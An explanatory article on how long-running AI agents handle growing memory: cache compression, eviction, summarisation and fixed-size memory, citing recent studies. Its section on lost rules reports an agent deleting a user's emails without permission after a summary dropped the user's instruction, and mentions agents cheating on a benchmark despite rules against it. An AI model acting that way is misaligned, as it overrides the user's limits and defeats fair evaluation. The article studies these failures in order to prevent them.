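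DeepSeek's prices have fallen too. Franzen lists off-peak prices per million tokens of $0.003 for cached input, $0.15 for new input and $0.60 for output. Peak prices are double. In the earlier example of 500 steps without restarts, rereading would cost $0.70 off-peak, compared with $47 for Claude Fable 5.2. Claude is a much more capable model, so cache size doesn't explain the whole difference. Rereading would still make up about 70% of the DeepSeek bill.

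Patel's hypothetical agent with a month of experience and 100 million tokens in context would need 89 GB instead of 33 TB. That is less than half the memory of one B200, though the weights would need other chips. For every token it generated, the model would have to search about 17 GB of index keys, which would take the B200 around 2 milliseconds. The hardware could therefore handle a context this long, but it is much less certain that the model could, because DeepSeek trained it on contexts of at most a million tokens, and it would have to pick 512 useful entries out of 50 or 100 million.

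It isn't clear how far these calculations apply to the most capable agents, because the companies behind them keep their cache sizes secret. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could have copied DeepSeek's methods from its public reports and model weights, or found better ones. But adopting such a design takes substantial training. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash with sparse attention from the start, and Lai and colleagues needed another 400 billion tokens of training to convert their test model.

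## Can a running agent's cache be compressed or trimmed without harm?

DeepSeek trained its models to work with small caches. An operator who serves a finished model can't change its design, but can shrink the cache in three ways. Quantization stores each number with fewer bits. Eviction deletes the entries of tokens that seem unimportant during a session. Merging replaces many entries with a few new ones that should have nearly the same effect on the model. All three lose information, and whether this does harm depends on what the agent has to do next.

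### Fewer bits per number

The simplest way to store 16-bit numbers in 4 bits is to divide them by a common scale and round each one to the nearest available value. This works badly for keys, which often contain a few numbers much larger than the rest. The large ones determine the scale, and most of the others round to zero. Chakrabarti, Limpus and colleagues (2026), in *UltraQuant*, describe a method from the chip company AMD that deals with this:

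1. Multiply each vector by a fixed rotation matrix, which spreads the large numbers over all positions.
2. Split the vector into groups of 32 numbers and find the largest absolute value, m, in each group.
3. Set the group's scale to 0.156 × m, rounded to a power of two.
4. Divide the numbers by the scale and round each to the nearest of 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6.

A group takes 16 bytes for the numbers and one for the scale, which comes to 4.25 bits per number. The model rotates its queries the same way, so the rotation doesn't change how well they match the keys.

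The AMD team ran a complete coding agent on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software bugs. MiniMax M2.5 solved 62 tasks with a 16-bit cache, 62 with an 8-bit cache and 59 with the 4-bit cache. Qwen3-235B solved 28, 21 and 24. There is no obvious reason for Qwen3-235B to do worse with 8 bits than with 4, so chance probably shifts these scores by several tasks.

The gain in capacity was much clearer. When Chakrabarti and colleagues replayed recorded Claude Code sessions, the server with the 4-bit cache started answering 2.7 times as many requests within two minutes for MiniMax and 4.4 times as many for Qwen, partly because it kept more old caches in memory, which reduced prefill. But 4-bit caches are not always harmless. MiniMax's score on RULER, a test of finding items in long texts, fell from 74 to 67.

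Compressing the cache to 2 bits can make an agent fail on almost every turn. In *TRACE*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on conversations that required calling software tools. The model completed 47.2% of turns correctly with a 4-bit cache and 0.3% with a 2-bit cache.

### Deleting or merging entries

To delete entries, the server has to guess which ones later tokens will need. Many methods use a sample of queries as a stand-in for future ones. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Online KV Cache Compaction for LLM Agents*, use this procedure in each layer and head:

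1. Compute the attention weight αᵢⱼ that each sample query i gives to each stored entry j.
2. Give each entry the score sⱼ = √((1/q) Σᵢ αᵢⱼ²), where q is the number of sample queries.
3. Keep the m entries with the highest scores and delete the rest.

*Fast KV Compaction via Attention Matching* (2026) introduces attention matching, a merging method that starts by choosing which keys to keep in a similar way. It then adds a bias to each remaining key so that together they receive as much attention as the full set did. Finally, it uses least squares to fit new values for these keys, keeping the layer's output for the sample queries close to the original. The remaining entries can therefore carry some of the information from the deleted ones.

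Singh finds that quantization reduces quality gradually, while eviction can cause sudden failures. The loss is essentially zero at 8 bits and very small at 4 bits if the method handles the large numbers in the keys, but 2 bits work only with more elaborate formats. With eviction, models kept 96% to 99% of their scores on broad long-context benchmarks when only a quarter of the entries remained, but performance can collapse if the answer depends on one particular passage that was evicted. Singh recommends quantizing first and keeping at least half the entries unless a retrieval test shows that fewer are enough. The quality figures come from the developers of each method, who used different tests, so the general pattern is more reliable than the percentages.

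### What will the agent need later?

*SideQuest* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) gives an example of why past attention is a poor guide to what can be deleted from an agent's cache. A user asks about the long weekend after a conference. The agent searches the web, opens a page with the conference dates, and then looks for a calendar of public holidays. It doesn't need the conference page during the second search, so an eviction method may delete it. But the agent needs the page again at the end to cite it as a source.

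The accuracy of gpt-oss-20b on web research fell steeply in tests of three well-known eviction methods, with the cache limited to 16,000 or 24,000 tokens. Many runs ended in output that the agent program couldn't parse. A fixed limit also suits such work badly because some tasks needed only a few thousand tokens and others more than 120,000.

Tests on documents can miss these failures. *ARKV* (Lei and Ilager, 2026) combined eviction with quantization and preserved about 97% of accuracy on LongBench, a set of long-document tasks, with a quarter of the memory. In these tasks the model has the whole text before it answers, and its answer is usually short. An agent's server has to compress a tool result before anyone knows how the agent will use it, and the agent may need to write hundreds of tokens of code or a command that must be correct to the character.

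Yao and colleagues scored the same outputs leniently and strictly. They used KVzip, an eviction method, to reduce the cache of Qwen3-Coder-30B to a quarter of its full size. On a tool-calling benchmark, a score that gives credit for partly correct text stayed above 75% of its full-cache level, but the share of calls with exactly the right name and arguments fell below 10% of its full-cache level. On a coding benchmark, almost none of the outputs were validly formatted code changes.

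Small errors from compression add up over a long output. In one measurement, the model with the compressed cache gave each token about 98% of the probability it would have had with the full cache. Over 250 tokens, the probability of producing the same text falls to e^(−0.023 × 250), or about 0.3%, of its full-cache value. Different text isn't necessarily wrong, but few differences are acceptable in a program or a tool call.

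Results from document tasks seem a fair guide to how 8-bit and careful 4-bit quantization affect agents, since the coding test gave broadly similar results. They provide little evidence about whether eviction is safe for an agent.

What is deleted matters more than how much. In the conversations that Luo and colleagues studied, the model's input included descriptions of about 28 tools at each turn, but the reference solution used only 1.7 on average. Deleting the descriptions of all the unused tools removed 77% to 86% of the input and left the success rate about the same. Deleting equally many at random made the success rate collapse. In real use, the tools an agent will need aren't known in advance. When a small model predicted them, the server could remove 75% to 83% of the input, but the success rate fell by 3 to 5 percentage points.

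This saving is probably smaller in long coding sessions, where tool results take up more space than tool descriptions. The method also builds a new cache for every turn, so it loses most of the benefit of prefix caching.

### Removing outdated tool results

Kariyappa and Suh let the model decide what to remove. Every few steps, their system, SideQuest, starts a second stream of output from the same cache. In that stream, a special phrase switches the model to memory management, and the model lists the tool results it no longer needs. The agent continues its work in the meantime. When its current step ends, the server deletes the listed results and the text of the second stream.

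SideQuest reduced the peak cache size of gpt-oss-20b by 56–65%. Accuracy fell by up to 2% on FRAMES, a set of research questions about Wikipedia articles, and by 5% on BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find. A server with one H100 produced 84% more tokens per second on FRAMES. SideQuest requires some fine-tuning, and the training data came from 215 successful FRAMES runs, which may explain why accuracy fell more on BrowseComp.

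*Contexture* (Hong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed rules instead of the model's judgement to decide what can be removed from an agent's history. Reading or editing a file makes earlier views of it outdated, and repeating a command does the same to its previous output. A failed test result stays until the same test passes. Once all the tool results of a step are outdated, the model's reasoning and tool calls in that step can also be removed. In recorded sessions, these rules marked 64% of the final history as removable.

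Removing text from the middle of a history, like any other edit, normally makes the cache for everything after it unusable. In *Leyline*, Ma, Eitzinger and Köstler (2026) cut the removed span out of the cache and keep the later entries, which still carry traces of the deleted text. Two sessions with the same visible text can then have different caches, so the server must also record which edits it has made (*Cache Engineering for Agents*, 2026).

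Contexture instead runs prefill again on everything after the cut. This makes the cache exact for the remaining text, but it can take a lot of computation. In one test, removing 2,000 tokens from a context of 64,000 meant the server had to process 41,000 tokens instead of 1,500. Contexture therefore waits at least two steps after marking a result for removal. If the server has already lost the cache for the text after the marked result, the removal adds no computation and happens at once. Otherwise, Contexture removes the result only when active requests fill more than 80% of the cache memory and the server would lose at most six cached tokens for each token removed.

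Hong and colleagues tested Contexture with Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, using two agent programs on command-line tasks and questions about code. With the same limit on delays, the server completed 20% to 73% more sessions per minute than with the best alternative that didn't simply hide old results. In one setup they examined closely, Contexture removed about 25% of input tokens, much less than the 64% the rules allow. Most tests replayed recorded sessions. When agents ran live in that setup, the gain over keeping everything was 13%, compared with 24% in the replay.

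With text removed, success rates averaged 1.4 percentage points higher than with the full history, though this gain may be due to chance. In the worst case, they were 3.7 points lower. In one test, waiting longer before removing text lowered the success rate by 6 to 7 points, which Hong and colleagues attribute to outdated text staying in the context. But keeping all of it lowered the rate by only 2 points, which doesn't fit their explanation well. The results still show little sign of serious harm from this method. A cruder method, which hides all but the ten latest tool results, lowered success rates by 3 to 28 points.

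Contexture also makes mistaken deletions easier to undo. The agent program keeps the complete history and sends it with each request, so the server could restore a deleted passage by running prefill on it again. But the current rules cover only files and commands, so an agent that reads web pages or email would need others.

### Compressing each step once

Rules like these leave most text untouched. Liu and colleagues compress everything except the initial instructions, tool descriptions and question. In their main tests, the server reduces each completed step to 20% of its entries and never compresses it again. They tried this on two web research benchmarks, BrowseComp-Plus and WideSearch. The table shows scores with eviction, in percent:

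| When the server compresses a step | Qwen3.5-4B, BrowseComp-Plus | Gemma-4-E4B, BrowseComp-Plus | Qwen3.5-4B, WideSearch | Gemma-4-E4B, WideSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 46.0 | 33.0 | 44.6 | 31.9 |
| At once, using queries from a repetition of the step | 32.8 | 9.0 | 24.6 | 17.2 |
| At once, using queries from end markers | 45.3 | 21.5 | 24.3 | 15.7 |
| One step later, using the agent's next queries | 44.0 | 27.5 | 37.3 | 25.9 |

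Waiting one step before compressing helped in most cases because the server could identify which entries the agent used. Waiting three or five steps helped further, but left more uncompressed text in memory. The more complex merging method had no consistent advantage over eviction.

Larger models lost less accuracy. Qwen3.5-27B answered 52.5% of BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly with the full cache, 52.0% with eviction and 51.0% with merging. The longest cache shrank from 613,000 tokens to about 175,000. In a simulation based on measured speeds, the server handled 3.3 times as many questions per hour with eviction and 4.2 times as many with merging. Gemma-4-31B improved slightly, partly because it ran out of memory in some runs with the full cache.

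Although the scores barely changed, the agent did more work. With eviction, Qwen3.5-27B took an average of 31 steps instead of 18. In another comparison, the share of searches that nearly repeated an earlier one rose from 11.7% to 21.3% when the server compressed the cache immediately. The agent was apparently looking up information again after losing it from the cache. Repeating a search is easy, but an agent can't always repeat a command that changed something, or recover a remark its user made hours ago. Liu and colleagues did not test coding or other work that changes files.

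### Compressing the same entries again and again

If the server compresses each step only once, the cache still grows, but more slowly. To keep it at a fixed size, the server has to compress old entries again whenever new ones arrive. In *Repeated KV cache for long-running agents*, a post from the AI hosting company Baseten, O'Neill (2026) tested this repeated compression on a small model, Qwen3-4B, using attention matching.

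The model received the medical records of one fictional patient after another, about 12,000 tokens each, and answered multiple-choice questions about all of them. After each patient, the server reduced the cache to 4,096 entries. By the fourth patient, this amounted to 12-fold compression, with these results:

- **Full cache:** 81.3% correct.
- **Compressed once from the original text, each patient separately:** 52.8%.
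- **Compressed once from the original text, all patients together:** 46.4%.
- **Compressed again after every patient:** 30.5%.

The model scored 34.0% with no records, so the repeatedly compressed cache was apparently useless for these questions. Most of the loss came from the strong compression itself, but repeating it lowered the score by another 16 points.

Each round tries to reproduce the output of the previous cache, including its errors. O'Neill describes the growth as:

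**error after the next round ≤ A × error so far + new error**

A depends on how stable the least-squares fit is. If each round adds an error of 1 and A is 0.5, the upper bound on the total error never exceeds 2. If A is 1.5, the bound reaches 8.1 after four rounds and keeps growing. In practice, A differs between attention heads, and a few unstable heads cause most of the damage.

This test imitated an agent's growing memory, but it measured factual recall rather than performance on an agent's tasks. O'Neill also left out the most useful part of the original method, which gives sensitive attention heads more cache entries. *Fast KV Compaction via Attention Matching* reports a preliminary result in which repeated compression preserved performance on AIME, a mathematics competition, but a proof may depend on fewer old details than a set of medical records does.

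The server can stop the errors from accumulating by compressing the original text again every few steps. But then it has to run prefill on the whole history, which takes longer as the history grows.

### Checking the output against the full cache

Yao and colleagues avoid the loss of quality by using the compressed cache only for guesses. Their system, VeriCache, repeats four steps:

1. The model drafts about 25 tokens using the compressed cache, which stays in HBM.
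2. The server loads the full cache from host memory.
3. In a single pass, the model uses the full cache to predict the token at every position of the draft.
4. The server keeps the draft up to the first disagreement, corrects that token, and continues from there.

The output is the same as with the full cache, apart from small random differences in the hardware's arithmetic. The method saves time because the chip reads the full cache once per draft instead of once per token. With the cache compressed to a quarter of its size and drafts of 30 tokens, about 19 tokens per draft were correct for Qwen-32B and 23 for Llama-70B. While some sessions draft, the server loads the full caches of others, so the chip rarely waits. Total throughput rose by a factor of 1.9 to 2.7 in long-context tests, and by up to 4.3 when a separate drafting method was added.

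The server has to store the full cache as well as the compressed one, so total memory use goes up, and the full cache still grows with every token. Each check also moves the full cache over a comparatively slow link. On the server with eight H100s, links of 64 GB per second each could load a 42 GB cache about 12 times a second. At 23 correct tokens per check, that allows about 280 tokens per second in total, less than the 490 that the same server can reach with full caches in HBM.

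VeriCache therefore helps mainly when the model's weights leave little memory for caches. In tests by Yao and colleagues, its gain rose from 1.6-fold to 2.7-fold as the share of HBM available for caches fell from 74% to 20%.

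## Do agents need their whole history in context?

An agent program can also shorten the history before sending it to the model, so the server never has to store the part that was cut. Some researchers argue that this does little harm because models use long inputs poorly, so an agent becomes unreliable before it runs out of memory. Others argue that an agent can do nearly all its work with a short context and notes, which would let it run for a long time without a growing cache.

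### Accuracy with long inputs

The 2024 study "Lost in the Middle" found that models often overlooked information in the middle of a long text. In 2025, the database company Chroma described a broader decline, which it called "context rot". *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) summarises Chroma's finding as a fall in performance as the input grew, even when the text contained the relevant information. Both studies tested models that are now several generations old.

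*You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan et al., 2026) tested newer models on 100 questions about sets of documents averaging around 100,000 tokens. Each model either received all the documents at once or worked as an agent that searched them as files and read short passages. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 65% correctly with the whole documents and 84% by searching. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is newer, scored 82% and 83%, so it used the full input almost as well as selected passages. The gap for Opus 4.5 may overstate how much length hurts, because the model wrote fewer than 500 tokens per question with the whole documents, while the searching agent wrote about 3,000 and had more room to reason.

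Models now find single facts more reliably than they use many facts together. The Counting-Stars test scatters 32 numbers through texts of up to 128,000 tokens. With the whole text in context, Opus 4.5 averaged 98.5% but gave a completely correct answer in only 65.1% of cases. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 99.3% and 76.6%. Small independent errors would have about this effect. A model with a 98.5% chance of getting each number right has a 62% chance (0.985³²) of getting all 32 right.

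Belcak and colleagues report much larger gaps on three other synthetic tests, but those gaps probably don't measure how well models use long texts. One of the tests, BABILong, had 550 questions with texts of 64,000 to a million tokens. If the questions were spread evenly over the five lengths, the texts would total about 215 million tokens, yet the whole-text runs logged only about 70 million, which suggests that much of the text never reached the models.

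As an agent's history grows, it becomes more distracting, because much of the added text is old file contents and failed attempts. Two experiments suggest that this clutter does limited harm. Salle and colleagues varied how much text agents accumulated before summarising, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, and the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed. However, summarising earlier reduces clutter but loses information more often, so the two effects could have cancelled out. In *AutoCompact*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran the same trained coding model with and without applying the summaries it wrote. With a limit of $4 per task, applying them raised the success rate by only 1.9 percentage points.

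For models with large caches, memory therefore seems to become a limit before poor use of long contexts does. On the server with eight H100s, total output had already fallen 16-fold at 128,000 tokens, while DeepSeek-V4's retrieval was still stable at that length. Its retrieval declined visibly beyond that, so accuracy may limit a model with a very small cache before memory does. None of these experiments includes the strongest models of late 2026.

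### Methods for keeping the context short

The most common method is compaction:

1. The agent program sends the growing history as usual until it passes a threshold.
2. The program asks the model to summarise its work so far.
3. It starts a new conversation that contains the general instructions and the summary. Many programs also copy the user's original task word for word.
4. The agent continues from there. At the next threshold, the model writes a new summary from the old one and everything that has happened since.

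Belcak and colleagues found that the best summaries were briefs for the remaining work rather than accounts of the past. They contained the task almost verbatim, the current plan and next steps, the criteria for completion, and pointers to relevant files.

A simpler method hides old tool outputs. Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) found in *The Complexity Trap* that tool outputs made up about 84% of the tokens in an average step of a coding agent. Their program replaces each output more than ten steps old with a short placeholder and keeps the model's reasoning and commands. This slows the growth of the context but doesn't stop it. Each step also hides another output, which changes the earlier text, so the server has to rerun prefill on roughly the last ten steps.

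The agent can also keep notes in files, or the program can save the whole conversation to disk. The 100 million tokens that Patel imagined would take about 400 MB as plain text, compared with 33 TB as cache. The agent then searches the files and reads only what it needs. In the tests by Belcak and colleagues, one command returned at most 8,000 characters at a time.

An agent can instead divide the context among sub-agents. The main agent hands part of the task to a sub-agent that starts with an empty context. The sub-agent's searches and mistakes stay in its own context, and only its result returns to the main agent. Context-Folding lets a single agent do something similar. The agent branches off to work on a subtask, then replaces the branch with a summary. Salle and colleagues leave comparing sub-agents with the best compaction method to future work.

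Recursive language models keep a long input out of the context by storing it as a variable in a programming environment. The model writes code to inspect or split the text, calls itself on selected pieces, and combines the answers. The text can be much longer than any single context, although the model may need many calls to cover it.

Developers can also train a model to maintain a memory of limited size. MemAgent trains a model to keep a fixed-length text memory while it reads a long input, using reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from whether its attempts succeed or fail. MEM1 applies a related method to web navigation and questions that need several searches. Lindenbauer and colleagues point out that MEM1's test runs were only hundreds of tokens long, so they provide little evidence about long agent sessions. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and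 colleagues, 2026) describes a wider shift from hand-written rules about what an agent should keep to training it to decide.

### Hiding old outputs compared with summarising them

Lindenbauer and colleagues compared keeping the full history, hiding outputs and summarizing on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The summaries covered 21 steps at a time and left the latest ten unchanged. The table gives the share of problems solved and the average cost per problem.

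| Model | Full history | Old outputs hidden | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

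In most cases, both methods cut the cost by about half and changed the success rate by less than the margin of error, which was about four points. Lindenbauer and colleagues mark both losses for Gemini with reasoning as statistically significant, and the nine-point loss with summaries is large. They nevertheless conclude that neither method significantly reduces performance.

Summaries were not clearly better than hiding old outputs. They also made some agents run longer: Gemini without reasoning took an average of 52 steps with summaries and 44 with hidden outputs. Lindenbauer and colleagues suspect that a summary conceals signs of failure that would otherwise make the agent stop. Writing the summaries accounted for up to 7.2% of the total cost. On a sample of 50 problems, hiding outputs first and summarising only much later cost 7% less than hiding alone and 11% less than summaries alone.

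The good results for hiding outputs don't carry over to all agents. In a second agent program, OpenHands, keeping only ten steps of outputs drastically lowered performance, so Lindenbauer and colleagues had to raise the window to 58. A window of ten outputs also caused the losses of up to 28 points in the Contexture tests. The longest sessions there reached 100,000 to 228,000 tokens, so the agents probably needed more of what the program had hidden. Salle and colleagues tested a gentler version that kept the latest 40,000 tokens of tool output and also used summaries. On PaperBench, which asks agents to reproduce research papers, it did about as well as summaries alone.

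Summaries had mixed results in Hong and colleagues' tests of Contexture. With a threshold chosen for each setup, success rates ranged from 8 points below to 6 points above those with the full history. In their recordings, the agent had to wait a median of 91 seconds for each summary.

### How short can the context be?

In the most extensive recent comparison, Belcak and colleagues limited contexts to between 8,000 and 48,000 tokens, depending on the test. They also tested a method that keeps only one action in each context. After every action, the model updates a written description of the state of its work, and the program discards the rest of the context. The table shows success rates and the cost of running each full benchmark at list prices.

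| Test | Model | Full history | Limit of 48,000 tokens | Limit of 16,000 tokens | One action per context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.0%, $420 | 73.6%, $380 | 68.8%, $313 | 70.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4%, $168 | 88.8%, $186 | 84.6%, $203 | 82.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 47.2%, $88 | 50.6%, $115 | 48.3%, $90 | 51.8% |
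| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.6%, $49 | 88.8%, $47 | 85.4%, $61 | 84.3% |
| FRAMES | Claude Opus 4.5 | 81.0%, $508 | 79.7%, $370 | 79.6%, $328 | – |
| FRAMES | GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.2%, $207 | 88.7%, $249 | 87.1%, $272 | – |

Even limiting agents to one action per context did little harm to scores on the two programming tests, although the typical context then peaked at only 7,000 to 9,000 tokens. With contexts that short, the eight H100s in the earlier example could hold 190 sessions instead of eleven. On the FRAMES search tasks, however, every limit lowered both models' scores, by 1.3 to 3.7 points.

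These tasks are a weak test of long histories because most of the histories are short. On SWE-bench Verified, the median full history was 32,000 tokens for Opus 4.5 and 18,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, far below the 119,000 cached tokens in TraceLab's median step. With a limit of 48,000 tokens, at least half of the tasks needed no summary. GPT-5.6 Sol still scored 4.4 points higher with the limit than with the full history, so chance probably shifts these scores by several points.

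The cost savings are less certain than the accuracy. Belcak and colleagues estimate that short contexts make the agent tasks 2.2 to 8.8 times cheaper, but they assume that companies would charge about a fifth as much per token with 16,000 tokens of context. Their H100 servers give this some support, generating 3.6 to 7 times as many tokens per second at 16,000 tokens as at 256,000. At actual list prices, though, the 16,000-token limit cut the SWE-bench bill for Opus 4.5 by 26% but raised it by 21% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote much more output. *RevengeBench* (2026) reports savings of 11–22% from compaction, with comparable or better results, in a small test with GPT-5 on two games.

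Performance often dropped more in smaller models. With a 16,000-token context, Qwen 3 Coder Next fell from 53.0% to 3.6% on SWE-bench Verified, mostly because its long outputs left little room for progress between summaries. But Qwen 3.6 27B lost only 3.6 points.

### Training a model to write and use summaries

Zhang and colleagues taught Qwen3-Coder-30B to decide when to summarise. A stronger model watched it work and corrected summaries that were badly timed or left out information, as well as actions that ignored the summary. The program carried out the corrected version, and the run continued from there. They trained the model on 1,052 of these runs, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded it only for passing a task's tests.

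The original model solved 30.4% of SWE-bench Verified with its full history and 28.8% with automatic compaction at 16,000 tokens. The trained model solved 39.6%. Most of this gain probably came from better coding, since using the summaries added only 1.9 points with a budget of $4 per task. With a budget of $0.10 per task, the summaries added 19.9 points because cheaper steps let the agent take more of them before the budget ran out.

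Training can also reduce the extra work that summaries cause. In *CompactionRL* (2026), a model needed fewer compactions and tool calls after training to work across its own summaries.

A simple rule for when to compact would take less compute than training, but it may not help much. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Does an Agent's History Tell You When Compaction Will Hurt?*, analysed 590 points where an agent had compacted its context. At each point, they compared the errors and repeated calls the agent made when it continued with the old context and with the summary. The agent's recent behaviour only weakly predicted whether the summary would do harm. The best simple rule avoided 21% of the harmful compactions while allowing 84% of all compactions.

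### What survives when a summary replaces the history?

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested compaction more severely in *CompAct-Bench*. They selected 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts, stopped a successful run partway through, and had a model compress the history to 10% of its length. The agent then continued from the same point, with only as many actions as the original run had left.

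The agent completed 56.7% of the tasks on average across twelve summarising models, and 68.5% with the best summariser, Claude Opus 5. Compaction probably didn't cause all of the failures, because an agent that succeeds three times can still fail a fourth, and a new attempt may need more actions than the original. The compression was also extreme, reducing an average of 2,300 tokens to about 230 for coding tasks stopped a quarter of the way through, whereas ordinary agents compact much longer histories.

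The more useful result is the difference between coding and web search:

| Point at which the history was compressed | Coding tasks completed | Search tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 64.0% | 52.9% |
| 50% | 72.7% | 42.6% |
| 75% | 86.1% | 34.6% |

A coding agent's progress is mostly in the files it has changed. When the agent started from the files at the 75% point, with neither the history nor a summary, it completed 71.9% of the coding tasks. With the same number of actions but the original files, it completed 15.6%. A search agent's evidence is only in its context, so the later it loses that context, the more evidence it loses.

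Bad summaries can cause failure in different ways. When a summary left out important information, the agent more often repeated work it had already done. Other summaries presented a tentative finding as established, and this error was more common in runs that stopped early with a wrong result than in runs that used up all their actions.

Salle and colleagues studied much longer runs, with time limits of six to ten hours. When the agent program compacted the context at 160,000 tokens, the GPT models averaged 15 to 28 summaries per run. GPT-5.4 showed no decline on PaperBench even after 16 or more summaries. An older model, GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 0.38 at this threshold and about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens or more. Each PaperBench result comes from only three papers, with two runs per paper, so the study could have missed small effects.

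At TraceLab's average speed and growth, an agent that restarts at 200,000 tokens would need a new summary about every 47 minutes. Twenty-eight summaries would therefore cover about a day of nonstop work, and a month would take roughly 900. The good results for GPT-5.4 are evidence that summaries can work for a day, but they don't show whether summaries can work for a month.

### How a rule disappears

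Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, give a clear example of what a summary can lose. They tested an agent based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in 100 sessions:

1. The user asks the agent to review an inbox and suggest emails to delete, and adds: "don't act until I tell you to."
2. The agent reads emails until its context exceeds 100,000 tokens. It deletes nothing in any session.
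3. The program replaces the history with a summary, which omits the user's rule in 75 sessions. In one of them, the summary describes the task as deleting promotional emails and spam.
4. The user sends a short message such as "continue". The agent deletes emails without permission in 30 sessions.

The summary omitted the rule in 28 of those 30 sessions. When the user repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with unauthorised deletions fell to 13. The remaining deletions probably happened because the summary still made deletion look like the task.

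In broader tests, Wang and colleagues added rules to contexts of about 100,000 tokens, and the summaries kept only 17% of the rules on average. That figure is probably too low for ordinary use, because most of the summarising models were small. Some contexts also joined more than a hundred unrelated conversations, so an early rule could easily have looked irrelevant.

Salle and colleagues examined 44 real coding sessions and found that the next summary preserved 81% of the user's instructions. Summaries dropped 6.2% of the descriptions of features to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, which doesn't include such rules.

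Agents can also lose more information as they repeatedly summarize their history. In ProgramBench, a test in which agents rebuild existing software, the task includes three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of these rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the model was instructed to keep constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 lost far fewer rules than the GPT models. Agents that cheated had started before the first summary, so the study does not show that lost rules caused cheating.

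### Can the agent look things up again?

The usual reply is that nothing is lost if the program saves the full history. Belcak and colleagues use the example of an agent that tosses a coin many times and must later report the result of one particular toss. A short summary can't hold every result, but the agent can look up the one it needs in a saved log.

Searching saved history works when the agent knows that it is missing something and how to find it. An agent asked about the 500th toss knows what to search for, but an agent told to "continue" has no reason to search for a rule about deleting emails. When Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file and put its location in the summary, no model scored better on their benchmarks, and GPT-5.3-Codex did worse on PaperBench.

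Some tasks also need too much of the history at once for looking up a few passages to be enough. According to Salle and colleagues, a GPT-5 agent with compaction scored 70.5 on BrowseComp-Plus, which requires finding facts in a collection of web pages. The same kind of agent scored 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs, where the answer depends on almost every line of the input. For a task like that, the agent must either process everything together or work through it systematically in parts. Reading the log also won't necessarily undo the damage if the agent has already deleted an email or changed a database.

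The user's rules can be preserved fairly simply. Wang and colleagues used a separate program to extract the rules and attach them unchanged to each summary. This preserved more than 90% of the rules in their three test settings, and models followed them in 93% to 96% of cases. Keeping the user's messages word for word would also preserve the rules, and it would take up little memory in most agent sessions because tool outputs make up most of the text.

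It is harder to preserve what an agent has learned from its own work, such as why it rejected an approach. When Salle and colleagues removed a model's earlier reasoning before each summary, GPT-5.4's score on PaperBench fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Claude Opus 4.6 was unaffected.

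## Do persistent agents need a memory of fixed size?

Summaries and notes keep an agent's context short, but they leave the model unchanged. An agent that has spent a month learning how a company's software behaves starts each new context with the same weights as on its first day, plus whatever text it reads. Some researchers instead want to build a fixed-size memory into the model that changes with every token. McDermott, Heath and Parhi (2026), in *Position*, argue most directly that agents running for months or years need such a memory.

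### The argument from fixed hardware

Their goal is a model that reads an endless stream of tokens, picks up facts, tasks and trends from it, and uses them to answer later questions. The argument has three premises:

1. The stream has no known end.
2. The hardware stays the same.
3. The agent has no unlimited storage outside the model.

Under these conditions full attention must eventually fail, because its cache outgrows any fixed memory. Sparse attention that selects from a complete cache fails too, since the complete cache must still be stored. The model can only delete old entries or merge them. McDermott and colleagues reject deletion with an example: x is set to 5, y to x + 5, x to 3, and z to y + x. The final value of z, 13, depends on every line, so a model that has deleted one of them can't work it out.

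The example is a good argument for merging, but it doesn't have to happen inside the model. After the third line, an agent can find z from a written note with "x = 3, y = 10". The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the third premise, which limits how many notes the agent can keep.

McDermott and colleagues describe attention as regression, which means fitting a function to examples. Each key-value pair is an example, the query is a new input, and the layer's output is the prediction. Full attention keeps all the examples and averages the values whose keys are most similar to the query. Parametric attention, as they call it, uses each example to adjust a fixed number of parameters and then discards the example. Linear attention, state-space models such as Mamba, and test-time training all work this way.

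They admit that no current method is good enough. A single matrix is quick to update but holds little, while a neural network can hold more but takes a lot of computation to update. Many update rules learn only from the newest token and may overwrite older information. Most tests have used models with no more than about 8 billion parameters.

It is also unclear what such a memory should learn, because one that predicts values from keys more accurately is not always a better memory. A layer computes a token's key and value from the same vector, using two fixed matrices. In the simplest case, with one head and an invertible key matrix, a third fixed matrix can therefore turn any key into its value without error, yet it contains nothing from the text the model has read.

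### A memory made of one matrix

Linear attention replaces the cache of each head with a matrix S. For each token, the model multiplies the value v by the key k, which gives a matrix, and adds the result to S. To read the memory, it multiplies S by the query q:

**S_new = S_old + v kᵀ, output = S_new q**

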